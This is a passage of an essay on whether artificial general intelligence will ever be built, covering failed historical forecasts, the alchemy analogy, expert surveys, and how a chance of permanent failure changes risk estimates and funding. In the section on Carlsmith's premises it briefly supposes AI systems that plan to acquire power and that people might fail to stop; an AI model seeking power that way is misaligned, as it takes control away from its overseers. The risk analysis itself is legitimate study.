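The Wright brothers flew on 17 December, eight weeks after the article appeared. After a young pilot named Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) asked what Newcomb would have said about a machine of metal, wood and canvas that needed no new forces or materials. Newcomb's arithmetic was right, and he had said that it applied only to machines of the same design, but he mistook the limits of the parts he knew for limits on what anyone could do with them. Engineers changed the design and used petrol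 engines that were much lighter for their power than steam engines.

One famous failure doesn't show that such warnings are usually wrong, though. People still quote Newcomb because the Wrights proved him wrong so quickly, but because the many scientists who said that no one would ever build a perpetual-motion machine were right, hardly anybody quotes them.

### Forecasts about AI

Optimists about AI have made equally bad predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so both predictions came true nearly thirty years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That deadline passed four decades ago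 and machines still can't, but a missed deadline doesn't show that they never will.

Sceptics have often been wrong about the limits of AI. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess. Deep Blue could only play chess. More recently, in the written dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI safety researcher Tsvi argued that language models did badly at anything truly new, and his colleague Abram largely agreed. When Abram asked for a proof of a new theorem, the models usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and newer versions only made the mistake harder to spot. Models' mathematical results in 2026 have made that complaint out of date. Tsvi's point that the models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing has held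 up better.

Proven limits have held up best. No program can determine whether every other program will eventually halt, and the limits that Minsky and Papert proved for the simplest neural networks still stand. But each proof covers only the method it describes. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, yet Archimedes knew how to do it with a marked one.

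### The alchemists' gold

Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn cheaper metals such as lead into gold. Along the way they improved distillation, prepared strong acids and discovered phosphorus, but none of this brought them closer to making gold. Turning lead into gold requires removing three of the 82 protons in each lead nucleus. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei but leave the nuclei unchanged, so better furnaces or recipes could not have helped.

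Physicists eventually turned lead into gold. In 2025 researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that lead nuclei passing close to each other in its accelerator had lost three protons and become gold. This produced about 29 trillionths of a gram between 2015 and 2018.

Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in 1965, and the comparison is a fair warning against treating every useful discovery as progress towards the original goal. But someone who concluded in 1600 that nobody would ever make gold would have been wrong, even though the alchemists never succeeded. Physicists eventually made it in a particle accelerator, using theory developed by people who were studying something else. This still didn't provide the wealth most alchemists wanted, since the accelerator cost billions and the gold is worth almost nothing. AGI could likewise turn out to be possible to build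 but too expensive to use.

Davidson mentions alchemy as a case for which his method would need different inputs. People have been trying it for much longer, and he would assign a higher initial probability to it being impossible. That higher probability is easy to justify now that we know why the alchemists failed. The alchemists had no theory that could explain their failure, and people who want to know whether AI research is making the same mistake don't have one either.

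### What surveys and forecasts show

Most surveys are about when AGI will arrive, so they are a poor guide to whether it will. A partial exception is Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, posted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked experts to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents could also tick "never". Anyone who named a year for 90% left at most a 10% chance for all later years and "never" combined, so the experts who gave years thought permanent failure unlikely. A few of them named very distant years, which raised the mean answer for 90% to 2183.

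Later answers have varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median year for a 50% chance was 2060 in a 2022 survey of AI researchers and 2047 in a similar survey a year later. Asking about the full automation of labour, instead of machines that can do most human professions, changed the median by more than 69 years. If wording can affect the answers this much, the same surveys can hardly distinguish a 5% chance of "never" from a 15% chance. They may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

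Experts can also be too cautious. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. The AAAI survey covered only scaling, so it can't show how many experts expect permanent failure.

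Individual forecasts can be just as unstable. In the dialogue with Tsvi, Abram gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. He admitted that his estimate of how long superintelligence would take had varied from a few years to several decades, depending on whom he had talked to last.

### Carlsmith's first premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Unusually, he gives a separate probability to the first, that building the dangerous systems will be possible and affordable. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain by acquiring power. They wouldn't have to be AGI, because they could lack many ordinary human abilities.

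Carlsmith gave this premise about 65%, and said anything below 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him. The remaining 35% covers both systems that arrive after 2070 and systems that never arrive, so his probability for "never" must be lower than 35%.

His estimate for the whole argument was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Dividing the original 5% by 65%, his probability that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, gives 7.7%, the risk if that premise were certain. His doubts about that premise therefore lowered his estimate by less than three percentage points, far less than his doubts about the other five, such as whether the systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

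### How much the risk falls

If q is the probability that people never build AGI, the total risk from AI is

(1 − q) × r + q × s

where r is the risk if they do build it and s is the risk from lesser systems if they don't. Someone who puts r at 10% and ignores s, and who then accepts a 20% chance of permanent failure, should lower their estimate to

0.8 × 10% = 8%

If lesser systems would still pose a 2% risk, the total is 8.4%. This adjustment is appropriate only for estimates that assumed AGI would be built. Applying it to Carlsmith's 5% would count the possibility of failure twice, because he had already allowed for it.

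A fall from 10% to 8% would rarely change what anyone should do. How large q has to be before it does depends on how worthwhile the work was to begin with. Suppose a project to make AGI safer would be worth b times its cost if AGI were certain to arrive, and worth nothing if it never did. The project is worth doing as long as q is less than

1 − 1/b

If b is 1.25, a 20% chance of permanent failure is enough to make the project pointless. If b is 2, the chance has to be 50%, and if b is 10, it has to be 90%. Probabilities between 4% and 20% should therefore affect only projects that were barely worth doing. Abandoning the most valuable work would be justified only if the probability of permanent failure were about 89%, the result of the calculation that assumed an even chance of AGI in the first year.

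### "Not soon" and "never"

Doubting that AGI is imminent supports different policies from believing that it will never come, though people who argue the first often sound as if they were arguing the second. Suppose a government puts the chance of AGI at 50% within ten years, 40% later and 10% never. It pays for emergency measures that help only if AGI comes soon, such as monitoring the models that companies use today, and for slow work that helps only if AGI comes later, such as training researchers and negotiating treaties.

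| | Within ten years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After an argument for "not soon" | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After an argument for "never" | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The arguments for "not soon" and "never" make the emergency measures less likely to be useful by the same amount. But the argument for "not soon" also makes the slow work 50% more likely to be useful, while the argument for "never" does not. The government should therefore respond to the argument for "not soon" by moving money from emergency measures to slow work, and to the argument for "never" by spending less on AGI altogether.

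Tsvi argues for the first of these changes. He thinks people working to reduce the risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and he doubts it will. But he still wants to reduce the risk, and a longer wait would give slower approaches time to work.

Someone who expects humanity never to build AGI should put more effort into preventing harm from existing kinds of AI and reducing dangers unrelated to AI. They should also stop counting on AGI's benefits. A country that expects AGI to cure dementia or pay its future pensions may put off medical research and tax rises that it will need if AGI never comes.
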